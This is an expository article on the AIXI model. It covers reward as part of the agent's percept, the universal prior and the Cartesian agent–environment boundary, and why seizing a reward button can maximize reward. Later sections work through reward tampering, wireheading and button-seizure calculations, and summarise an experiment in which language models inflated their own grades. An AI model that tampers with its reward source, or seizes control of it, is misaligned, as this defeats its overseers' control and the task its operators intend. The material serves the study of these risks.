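# Reward as Part of AIXI's Percepts and the Boundary Between Agent and Environment

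## What does AIXI receive from its environment, and what does it maximize?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, an agent that learns how to act from numerical rewards and starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. Marcus Hutter built it from two older theories in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Sequential decision theory finds the best course of action given the probability of every outcome, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, supplies those probabilities when they are unknown. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's initial belief. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and theorists use it mostly as an upper limit for comparing agents that can exist.

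The model is also used in arguments about the risks of advanced AI. Some researchers conclude from it that a capable enough reward maximizer would try to take control of whatever delivers its reward. This conclusion could depend on two features of the design, that AIXI receives its reward as part of its input and that it is outside the world it acts on. Determining which feature supports which part of the conclusion requires knowing exactly what the model contains.

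### One cycle

In each cycle $k$, the agent sends an action $a_k$ and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward is a single number and can be 0 in most cycles. In chess, for example, it can be +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 in every other cycle. The action and the percept then join the history $a_1 o_1 r_1 a_2 o_2 r_2 \ldots$. AIXI keeps the whole history, so a decision can depend on any earlier cycle.

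Hutter's 2000 paper called reward "credit". It began with an agent and an environment that mirror each other, each a machine that reads what the other writes. Hutter then split the agent's input into a regular part and a credit, and made collecting credit the agent's goal. The agent therefore receives reward in the same message as its observation. He broke the symmetry deliberately because, he wrote, humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong, "not the other way round". *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same arrangement in its summary of AIXI, where the environment reads actions from one tape and writes both reward and observation on another.

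*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) defines an environment as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible percept, given the history and the latest action. The only restriction is that an action cannot change earlier percepts. A chess opponent, a slot machine and a teacher who hands out marks all fit this definition. Most reinforcement learning methods also assume that some compact "state" summarizes everything relevant about the past. AIXI instead uses the complete history as the state, so, as Hutter pointed out, no state ever occurs twice.

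### Policy, value and horizon

A policy is a rule that gives the next action after any history (in some versions, a probability for each action). To compare policies one needs a score, and the score is the value: the sum of future rewards that a policy brings on average in a given environment. For a policy $\pi$, an environment $\rho$ and a history $h$ that ends with cycle $t$, the value over the next $n$ cycles is

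$$V(\pi, h) = \mathbb{E}_\rho\,[\,r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \cdots + r_{t+n}\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\rho$ stands for the average over all the percepts that $\rho$ might send, each with its probability. The number $n$ is the horizon. Observations do not appear in the sum. They can help an agent to predict and so to earn more reward later, but they have no value of their own.

The horizon has to be long enough for the task. In Hutter's chess example, if only the next reward counts, every move except a winning one looks equally good, and the agent plays terribly. Finer rewards, such as for the pieces on the board, would not be enough to make it play well. The horizon must be much longer than a typical game.

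If AIXI maximizes the undiscounted sum of rewards over an unlimited future, a best policy may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment that gives a reward only the first time the agent takes a certain action. The reward is $1 - 1/t$ if the agent does so in cycle $t$. Waiting one more cycle always increases the reward slightly, but waiting forever yields nothing, so no policy is best. A finite horizon removes the problem. So does discounting, which multiplies each cycle's reward by a weight, with the weights shrinking fast enough for their sum to stay finite. The model doesn't specify which horizon or discount to use. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, lists this as the only nontrivial choice left once the universal computer and the sets of actions and percepts are fixed.

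### The universal prior

An agent that knows its environment can calculate the best policy, however long that takes. AIXI does not know its environment, so it begins by spreading its belief over every environment that a computer program can generate. A program of length $\ell$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

The universal prior is the probability that a universal computer, one that can imitate any other, produces a given series of percepts when coin flips supply its program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of 10 bits is $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand; for a program of 20 bits it is about one in a million. Hutter traces the idea to the philosophers Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that agrees with the evidence, and William of Ockham, who taught that one should prefer the simple ones.

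AIXI therefore needs no separate learning mechanism. It discards programs whose output contradicts the history, and the rest keep their relative weights. Wyeth and Hutter use a formulation that is equivalent up to a constant factor. It allows probabilistic candidates and gives each one the weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A candidate that gave a low probability to what happened then loses weight gradually. Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a program can compute those probabilities. The expected total squared error over an infinite future is at most proportional to the length of the shortest description of the true process.

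But what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, show this with a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code whose first digit separates vegetables from fruit, and whose second digit separates the two fruits, gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple 1/4. A code with one letter for each object gives all three 1/3. The choice of programming language affects the weights in the same way. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so the weights in two languages never differ by more than a constant factor, but that factor can be large.

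### The formula

Hutter's 2012 overview puts the whole agent on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ is the last cycle whose reward counts. $U$ is the universal computer, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

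The last sum adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$. AIXI has already received the percepts before cycle $k$, and the later ones are a hypothetical continuation. The sum is the weight of that continuation given the history.

The square bracket contains the goal, which is the total reward in the imagined continuation from the present cycle to the last.

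AIXI plans through the alternating sums and maxima to the left of the bracket. The sum over $o_m r_m$ averages over the percepts that could arrive in the last cycle, and $\max_{a_m}$ picks the best action for that cycle. The same two operations repeat for each earlier cycle, back to the present. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, with the opponent's best reply in place of the average. The operations have to alternate because a later action may depend on the percepts that arrive before it. At the far left, $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest expected total reward, and AIXI takes it.

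The letter $r$ has two roles. On the right, it is part of a program's output and is predicted just as the observation is, while the bracket adds up these rewards. Before a reward can be added, it has to be extracted from the percept, a step that the 2012 notation hides. Hutter's 2003 version shows this step by writing $x_k$ for the whole percept and $r(x_k)+\cdots+r(x_m)$ in the bracket. The function $r(\cdot)$ takes only a percept and returns its reward component. Two programs that output the same percepts after the same actions therefore give the same total reward, even though the worlds they describe may differ in other ways.

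### A two-step example

In a toy example of this procedure, the agent considers two candidate environments and can pull a left or a right lever, with two cycles remaining. Observations are blank, so the reward is the only informative part of the percept.

In both candidate environments, the left lever gives a reward of 0.3 on every pull. The right lever always gives 0 in environment A, while in environment B it gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The shortest description of A is one bit shorter than that of B, so A has twice the prior weight. If we ignore all other environments, the prior weights are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and the probability that the first pull of the right lever gives a reward of 1 is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

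After each percept, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that percept in that environment, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the right lever gives no reward. This has probability 1 in A and 1/4 in B, so the products are 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 and 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the new weights are 8/9 and 1/9. If the lever gives a reward, A is ruled out and B gets all the weight. Pulling the left lever leaves the weights unchanged, because its reward is the same in both environments.

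| First action | Reward received | Probability | Weights of A and B afterwards | Best second action | Total over both cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | Left (0.3 against 0.25) | 0.6 |
| Right | 1 | 1/4 | 0 and 1 | Right (0.75 against 0.3) | 1.75 |
| Right | 0 | 3/4 | 8/9 and 1/9 | Left (0.3 against 0.08) | 0.3 |

Starting with the right lever is worth 1/4 × 1.75 + 3/4 × 0.3 = 0.6625, which is more than 0.6, so the agent pulls right. With a horizon of one cycle, it would have compared 0.25 with 0.3 and pulled left, because it would have had no later pull in which to use what it learned from the first. AIXI has no separate preference for exploration. It tries something uncertain only when it expects the information to bring enough reward later.

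If pulling the left lever also switches on a lamp in environment B but not in A, a first pull on the left brings 0.3 and reveals which environment is the true one. The second pull then brings 0.3 in A and, on average, 0.75 in B, so the plan is worth 0.3 + 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.75. The agent now starts on the left. The lamp adds no reward itself, but observing whether it lights up changes the weights and therefore which lever the agent pulls second.

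The prior also affects the agent's choice. If B needs four more bits than A instead of one, its weight falls to 1/17. In the original version without the lamp, starting on the right is then worth only about 0.36, so the agent pulls left twice. The left lever behaves the same in both environments, so the agent learns nothing from these pulls. If B is the true environment, the agent misses the better lever and never receives evidence of its mistake.

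### Origin, approximations and present standing

Hutter developed the theory in a series of papers after 2000 and presented it in full in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He acknowledged its main drawback from the beginning. The last sum in the formula runs over infinitely many programs, and no general method can decide which of them will ever print the required percepts. Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a procedure exists whose answers eventually settle on the right action, but nobody can tell at any given moment whether they have settled.

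The 2000 paper already contained a computable substitute for AIXI, now known as AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any other agent within those limits, when performance is compared using provable estimates of reward. Its computation time per cycle is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For $l = 100$, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$, which makes AIXI*tl* too slow to use in practice.

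Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. They replaced the exhaustive look-ahead with a random sample of possible futures, and the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. The same agent learned a series of small games without receiving the rules. It played optimally, or nearly so, in all six tasks for which the optimum was known. It needed about 500,000 cycles of experience for noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and about 5 million for a simplified form of poker. In a version of Pac-Man it played imperfectly but kept improving with experience. The team acknowledged that it would be unrealistic to expect this agent to cope with real images or sound.

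In these experiments, reward was literally part of the percept. Each Pac-Man percept was a string of 24 bits, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward. The model predicted all 24 the same way, one after another. Only the planner treated the last 8 differently, by adding up the numbers they encoded.

Recent papers describe AIXI much as Hutter did. Wyeth and Hutter call it the standard approach to general reinforcement learning and write the percept as an observation followed by a reward, although their paper aims to allow goals other than summed reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, the weighted average of all candidate environments, then develops an alternative agent that predicts future sums of reward directly.

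*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, states that no agent collects more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, if the average uses the universal prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but also cites an earlier result that, for some choices of universal prior, AIXI never comes to act optimally, however long it runs. The lever that nobody pulls, in the last variant above, is a small example of the same problem, because good predictions about the actions an agent takes don't help it predict the results of actions it avoids. Adding deliberate exploration can fix this, but the resulting agent is no longer quite AIXI.

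Genewein and colleagues still treat AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They also concede that practical algorithms that scale have been hard to find, and that AIXI theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits for every combustion engine but is not a method for building one.

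## Where does the AIXI model draw the line between agent and environment?

In the AIXI formula, the agent and the environment exchange actions and percepts and share nothing else. Writers on AI call this separation a Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. They call an agent behind such a boundary dualistic. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and doesn't think the game is computing his thoughts.

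AIXI is not embedded in the sense used in later work, where an embedded agent's code, memory and computation are part of the world it acts on. Hutter's 2003 paper introduces AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but he meant only that it interacts with one.

AIXI's boundary between agent and environment combines four assumptions: the channel between them has a fixed form, nothing in the environment can alter the agent's policy, the environment model takes the agent's actions as given and does not predict them, and the agent computes more than any environment it considers. Theorists have since defined variants of AIXI that drop one of these assumptions and keep most of the rest, so it helps to locate each one in the mathematics.

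### A channel of fixed form

Before the first cycle, the designer specifies a set of possible actions, a set of possible percepts and a range for the reward. In the formula, the maxima run over the set of actions, and the sums that alternate with them run over the set of percepts. Hutter assumes that both sets are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $r_{max}$. Without limits of this kind, an expected reward might not exist, or no action might be the best one. (He needs rewards to be non-negative only for the time-limited AIXI*tl*.)

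The sets of possible actions and percepts can be enormous, but they never change. Hutter had in mind an agent that receives pictures from a digital video camera and sends pictures to a monitor, with a reward of a single bit. His example sizes are about $2^{16}$ bits per exchange, $2^{32}$ cycles in a lifetime and $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept, so the agent would meet only a tiny fraction of them. Because the sets are fixed, the environment can't deliver a reward above $r_{max}$, and it can't send a second percept between two actions. An engineer who adds another camera to the robot has to send its pictures through the existing percepts.

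The order of events is also fixed. Each environment program writes its percept before it receives the next action, so Hutter calls these programs chronological. Some of them eventually stop responding, so the theory lets the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than 1. This matters for whether AIXI can foresee the destruction of its hardware.

### A policy that nothing can overwrite

Hutter models the agent and environment as two machines that read each other's output. Each machine also has a work tape, where it stores its intermediate results, and he describes these tapes as "mutually inaccessible". The environment can therefore influence the agent only through the percepts it writes. It cannot erase the agent's memories, change its program or slow it down.

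The same protection affects how AIXI plans. The maxima for later cycles in the formula represent AIXI's own future decisions, so AIXI plans as if it will still have the complete history and choose perfectly in every future cycle. The formula has no term for the chance that a later choice will come from a damaged memory or an altered program. Percepts can change AIXI's behaviour a great deal, but they can't change the rule that turns histories into actions.

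### Actions as inputs

The programs in the formula output percepts but only read actions. Hutter marks this difference in his probability notation by underlining each symbol whose probability is in question, and he never underlines an action. Wyeth and Hutter write $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$.

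AIXI's hypotheses assign no probabilities to the agent's actions, so an action is never evidence about the environment. In the earlier example with two levers, the weights of environments A and B changed when a reward arrived, not when the agent pulled a lever. Suppose instead that the two hypotheses also predicted the agent's behaviour, and that a pull on the right had probability 0.9 according to B and 0.5 according to A. Pulling right would then raise the weight of B from 1/3 to about 0.47 before any reward arrived. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that learns from its own actions in this way.

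Given the past and the present action, the percept also cannot depend on the agent's policy or on how certain the agent was of its decision, as *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) states. The environment can therefore include a person who studies the agent's past moves and bets on the next one, but not a person who scans the agent's code and fills a box with money according to the choice it is about to make.

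This restriction spares AIXI a difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate with an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent can work out from its own code that it will take the ten, then taking the five has probability 0. To find out what would happen if it took the five, it has to divide by that probability:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{five}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and five})}{P(\text{five})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

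AIXI avoids this problem because it never assigns a probability to its own action. It feeds each possible action into every program and compares the results.

### An agent that computes more than its world

No program can compute the last sum in the formula, so AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. More precisely, AIXI considers lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that only rise towards the true value. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than these probabilities.

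*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is not lower semicomputable. The agent's initial set of hypotheses therefore doesn't include the true one, and its predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

AIXI*tl*, the computable substitute for AIXI, has the same gap. It runs far longer in each cycle than any program it considers, and it is too large to appear in its own hypotheses, as Rob Bensinger (2014) notes in the forum post *The Problem with AIXI*. Two identical copies of AIXI*tl* could never fully model each other.

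### What lies on the environment's side

None of the four assumptions protects the equipment that carries reward to the agent. Suppose a parcel-sorting robot runs AIXI, although no computer can actually do so. A person watches it put a parcel on the correct shelf, judges that it did well and presses a button. The button closes a switch, which sends current through a cable. A circuit turns the current into the number 1, and an input device writes that number into the percept beside the latest camera image. The agent reads the percept, the function $r(\cdot)$ extracts the 1, and the reward becomes part of the history.

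The AIXI model draws the line at the point of receipt, when the agent reads the percept. The person's judgement, the button, the cable, the circuit and the input device come before this point, so they belong to the environment, and in the formula one program $q$ computes the whole chain. After this point, the agent extracts, stores and adds up the rewards, and nothing can interfere with these steps.

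AIXI therefore cannot directly write a 1 into its own history, change the function $r(\cdot)$, or raise $r_{max}$. But its actions are inputs to $q$. An arm that lifts parcels may also reach the cable, and a message on a screen may change the person's judgement. Actions may affect any later percept, so AIXI's hypotheses include worlds in which its actions affect any link in this chain.

Mainstream reinforcement learning draws the line in much the same place. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) count a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors as parts of the environment, and they do the same with a person's or animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They also treat reward as external, even though a robot or an animal presumably computes it inside its body. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily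 lies outside it.

Sutton and Barto add that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still face a hard problem, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. An agent can therefore study and understand its reward mechanism without crossing the boundary.

Sutton and Barto say that the computation of reward must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily, because it defines the task. This tells a designer where to draw the line, but it does not keep a robot away from the circuit that computes its reward. If the robot can reach the circuit with a screwdriver, the circuit still counts as environment, because the robot can alter it only through physical acts that may fail, not arbitrarily. Under this convention, as in AIXI, tampering with the source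 of reward is an ordinary action on the environment.

Sutton and Barto also treat the boundary as movable. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torques on the tyres, the twitches of the driver's muscles or the choice of where to go. One robot may contain several agents, where a high-level agent's decisions are part of the situation a lower-level agent faces. In practice, designers set the boundary by choosing the actions, states and rewards for a particular task.

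Hutter's equations likewise work wherever the designer puts the line, but they require that everything on the agent's side be out of the environment's reach. That condition seems hard to meet anywhere in a physical robot, because someone who can cut the reward cable can usually also open the case and pull out the memory. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) observes that the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent, and lists the boundary between the two among the questions that a model of the agent could help clarify.

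### The charge of dualism

Demski and Garrabrant, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain the objection with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function that turns a series of button presses into pixels, and Alexei is clever enough to hold in his mind every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the environment that she is trying to improve, and her situation differs in four ways:

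- She has no well-defined input and output channels.
- She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one fully accurate model of it.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself, and has to make sure that the changes really help and leave her goals intact.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. Emmy's circumstances contradict all four of its boundary assumptions, though not one for one. For example, she is smaller than her environment, so she lacks the advantage in computing power, and she is made of ordinary parts, so her policy isn't protected from the environment. Her action is also a fact about the environment, so she has no function she can use to compare the results of different actions. Demski and Garrabrant stress that these complications are entangled. For example, a large enough environment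 might contain copies of Emmy, which would make it unclear which outputs count as hers.

They still see value in AIXI, because it makes them feel they really understand how Alexei works, and they want a theory that explains Emmy equally well. They find the same flaw, dualistic assumptions, throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, object that in the traditional framework the agent is immortal and has its own resources, independent of the environment's. They warn that an agent may behave in very risky ways if it does not recognize that something outside it might alter its computer or memory. They also argue that AIXI cannot, even in principle, predict changes to its own source code and memory, such as an update by its human operators. They say the same of AIXI*tl* and of the Gödel machine, a design for a program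 that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

Bensinger, who draws on arguments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects to how AIXI's hypotheses treat the world as a machine for producing the agent's experiences, with the agent's own thinking always outside that machine. He denies that the problem comes from AIXI being impossible to compute. A computable approximation would have the same defect and, unlike AIXI, would be a physical object that other objects could damage.

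### Can AIXI learn about its own hardware?

Bensinger's dialogue also contains the best-known reply, from Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. A program that describes the environment can include a description of the robot's own hardware. Engineers could attach a scanner that writes the states of the transistors into the percept. They could hold a magnet to a particular fuse and let the agent observe that its right arm slows down. Hutter's 2003 paper supports this reply, since it says that designers can give AIXI extra knowledge in any format during the first few cycles. They could, for example, give it a circuit diagram. After enough lessons of this kind, Xia argues, AIXI would hold the same beliefs as an agent that knew from the start that it was a physical object.

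The reply succeeds for any equipment between the agent and the rest of the world. If a technician swaps the wires to the robot's arms, the command to raise the left arm raises the right one. A program that describes the old environment plus a swap from that cycle onwards is another environment, slightly longer than the original, and AIXI will adopt it once the percepts support it. AIXI can learn the same way that a lens gets dirty or that a motor fails when it overheats. Orseau and Ring's claim would be too strong if it extended to new sensors, because AIXI can predict a new sensor that reports through the existing percepts.

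Bensinger argues that AIXI could correctly predict every reading of a memory scanner and still expect its future actions to result from an intact memory, because its equation allows no other possibility.

In the two-lever example, suppose AIXI has learned that it is in environment B, where the right lever gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and the left lever always gives 0.3. Ten pulls remain. A technician offers an extra reward of 0.5 for permission to erase the machine's memory with a magnet, after which the machine will pull left every time. The expected reward is 0.5 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.5 for accepting and 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 for refusing. But AIXI calculates that accepting is worth 0.5 + 7.5 = 8, because its formula takes the maximum over actions at every later step, which assumes that it will still pull the right lever. It therefore accepts, and its expected reward is 4 lower than if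 it had refused.

The defender can point out that AIXI also considers programs in which, after the magnet, the left lever moves regardless of what the agent commands. If such programs have a combined weight of $p$, accepting is worth $8 - 4.5p$, and AIXI refuses if $p$ is greater than 1/9. This requires AIXI to believe that its body will stop obeying its commands, but not that its memory can fail.

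The engineers might try to raise $p$ through safe practice, by disabling the memory for a few cycles and then restoring it. During those cycles the machine pulls left and receives 0.3 each time. If the restored history lists these pulls as the agent's own actions, $p$ does not change, because both kinds of program predicted a reward of 0.3 after a left pull. The only odd thing in the history is that the agent chose the worse lever, but AIXI's hypotheses do not predict actions, so that choice does not affect their weights.

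The result is different if the history contains the commands that an undamaged AIXI would have given. Commands to pull right are then followed by rewards of 0.3, but a working right lever gives only 1 or 0, so one trial would be enough to rule out the programs in which the magnet is harmless. Hutter's definition does not specify which kind of history to keep, because the command and the action never differ in the model. A fairly small addition to AIXI might therefore let it avoid many kinds of damage to its memory, although it would still explain them as faults in its body.

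Improvements to the agent's own thinking are harder to include in the model. AIXI's plans already assume perfect choices, so a faster processor or a larger memory has no value in them. Bensinger argues that AIXI*tl* would make such upgrades only because the movements involved lead its trainers to reward it. He makes a similar point about giving the agent small punishments whenever it starts to tamper with itself. The agent would learn what its trainers notice and punish rather than what harms it, and it might also learn that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button.

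People learn about their own brains partly by seeing what injuries and drugs do to others. Bensinger grants that AIXI can predict such effects in other people as well as anyone can, but argues that it has no hypothesis in which it is one of those minds. His argument is right in principle, though it may prove less in practice. AIXI's hypotheses include worlds with a robot that behaves very much as AIXI does and whose sensors deliver exactly the percepts AIXI receives. AIXI can use these hypotheses to predict nearly everything about the robot, including what happens when the robot's memory fails, but it still cannot conclude that its own next decision will come from the failed memory.

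AIXI can still model the source of its reward. According to the same dialogue, AIXI cannot understand its own memory, but given enough data it would learn about the people who press the reward button and find that the best way to maximize reward is to seize control of the button. These claims are consistent because the memory is on the agent's side of the boundary, while the button and the people who press it are on the environment's side, where AIXI can model them like anything else.

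## Why can controlling the percepts be the best way to maximize reward?

AIXI can learn how its reward button works, who presses it and what happens when something else does. It would then take over the button if a policy that does so has the highest value. Value depends on the rewards AIXI receives and not on what caused them, and no policy can beat one that brings the highest possible reward in every cycle. Both facts favour a takeover, but whether it is the best policy in a particular case also depends on how much reward AIXI would get by doing its intended task, how long seizing the button would take, how likely it is to succeed and how many cycles remain.

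### The cause of a reward has no weight

Wyeth and Hutter write out the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ as a sum over histories. In simplified notation, the value over $m$ cycles is

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\,\sum_{h}\, r_t \cdot P_\pi(h)\cdot P_\nu(h)$$

The inner sum runs over every possible history $h$ of $t$ cycles. Each term multiplies the last reward in $h$ by $P_\pi(h)$, the probability that the policy would choose these actions given the percepts, and by $P_\nu(h)$, the probability that the environment would send these percepts given the actions. The environment appears only in $P_\nu(h)$. If a second environment $\rho$ gives every percept the same probability as $\nu$ does, after every history and action, then replacing $\nu$ with $\rho$ changes no term, so every policy has the same value in both.

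*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on AIXI and similar agents, points out that a robot's reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. Suppose the parcel-sorting robot receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 whenever it puts a parcel on the correct shelf. In one world, a supervisor watches and presses the reward button. In another, a module gives the rewards with the same error rate. In a third, there is no warehouse, and a computer generates the camera images and the rewards. If the percept probabilities are the same in all three worlds, shelving ten parcels correctly has an expected reward of 9 in each. AIXI therefore has no reason to care which world is real, although the owner of the warehouse would care very much.

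The cause of a reward also makes no difference when AIXI compares two policies in the same world. Suppose the robot can press the button with its own arm, and each press also brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. Ten presses then have an expected reward of 9, the same as ten parcels. The camera images differ, but observations don't appear in the sum. AIXI is therefore indifferent between the two policies, and even a small difference in expected reward would settle the choice.

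In a Markov decision process, the standard model, the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that nothing in such a model identifies an action as tampering. To call an action tampering, someone has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and how the designer meant the agent to treat it.

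In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid, and the designer wants only diamonds. Two numbers, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine how much each object counts towards the reward. Each number is either −1 or +1, and the agent can switch them by standing on certain tiles. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives sets both numbers to +1 and then delivers rocks as well as diamonds. It keeps delivering them after tampering because the tiles change only how much each object counts.

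The equal-value argument requires the two environments to agree after every history and action, including those that never occur. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an AI to a bear cub whose trainers reward its tricks with fish. As long as the cub only does tricks, "tricks bring fish" and "fish come from the trainer's hand" predict the same percepts. They differ on what happens if the grown bear grabs the fish, so grabbing has a different value under each. The paper argues that an AI that understood its reward mechanism would be right to generalize in the second way.

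AIXI keeps both kinds of explanation and weights them by length. The second kind probably ends up with more weight once AIXI has seen enough of the room, because a program detailed enough to predict the camera images must already describe the button and the cable. Adding a rule that rewards keep following the parcels even after someone cuts the cable would take extra bits.

### Nothing beats the maximum in every cycle

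AIXI's rewards have an upper limit, which we can rescale to 1 without changing the best policy. The total over $n$ cycles is then at most $n$. A policy that gets a reward of 1 in every cycle reaches this total, so no policy has a higher value. The same holds with discounting, because the discount weights are the same for every policy.

The argument depends only on how much reward the agent receives, so control is sufficient for maximal reward but not necessary. If AIXI already receives 1 in every cycle by working honestly, it can't earn more by seizing the reward button and has no reason to prefer doing so. Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent gains nothing by tampering with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state.

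Few tasks, however, give the maximum reward in every cycle. A robot that receives 1 for winning a chess game and 0 in every other cycle gets only 1 from a game of 40 moves, even if it plays perfectly. If it controlled the button from the first move, it would get 40. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* emphasizes that an agent that controls its reward mechanism can collect the maximum at every step, even when nobody has asked it to do anything.

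Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, turn the upper bound into a short proof that manipulation wins. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some manipulating action always brings an expected reward of 1, that every honest action brings at most $r < 1$, and that the manipulating action is available in every state. Later rewards shrink by a factor $\gamma$ per cycle, so manipulating forever is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that works honestly for one cycle gets at most $r$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. The difference is at least

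$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r>0$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per cycle, the agent forgoes at least 0.2 (before discounting) each cycle it works honestly instead of manipulating its percepts. The result holds even for an agent that considers only the next reward, because the manipulation works immediately and without sacrificing any reward. A robot that first has to get to the button doesn't meet that condition.

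Africa and Ting tested a case close to an agent controlling its own percepts. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. In one condition, the model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward was an external measure.

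Control over the reward does not explain all of the inflated grading. Models whose grades did not affect the reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about three quarters of the answers right. The answer and the grade are separate outputs in this set-up, so a model can raise its grade without giving worse answers. These models learned their behavior through training and do not plan ahead as AIXI does, so the experiment illustrates the incentive but does not test AIXI's reasoning.

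### When is seizing the button worth the cost?

Suppose honest work pays 0.8 per cycle. Seizing the button takes 10 cycles, during which the reward is 0. With probability 0.9 the seizure succeeds and every later cycle pays 1. Otherwise every later cycle pays 0. With $N$ cycles left, the expected totals are

$$\text{honest work: } 0.8N \qquad\qquad \text{seizure: } 0.9\,(N-10)$$

Work and seizure are equal at $N = 90$, where both come to 72. With 50 cycles left, work is better, by 40 to 36. Seizure is better with 100 left, by 81 to 80, and with 1,000 left, by 891 to 800. Whether an agent with these beliefs about the button seizes it therefore depends only on its horizon.

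More generally, if honest work pays $w$, the seizure takes $c$ cycles and it succeeds with probability $p$, seizure is better when

$$N > \frac{p\,c}{p-w}$$

provided that $p$ is greater than $w$. If it isn't, no horizon is long enough. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Seizure is better when the horizon exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 90 cycles |
| Honest work pays 0.6 | 30 cycles |
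| Honest work pays 0.9 | Never |
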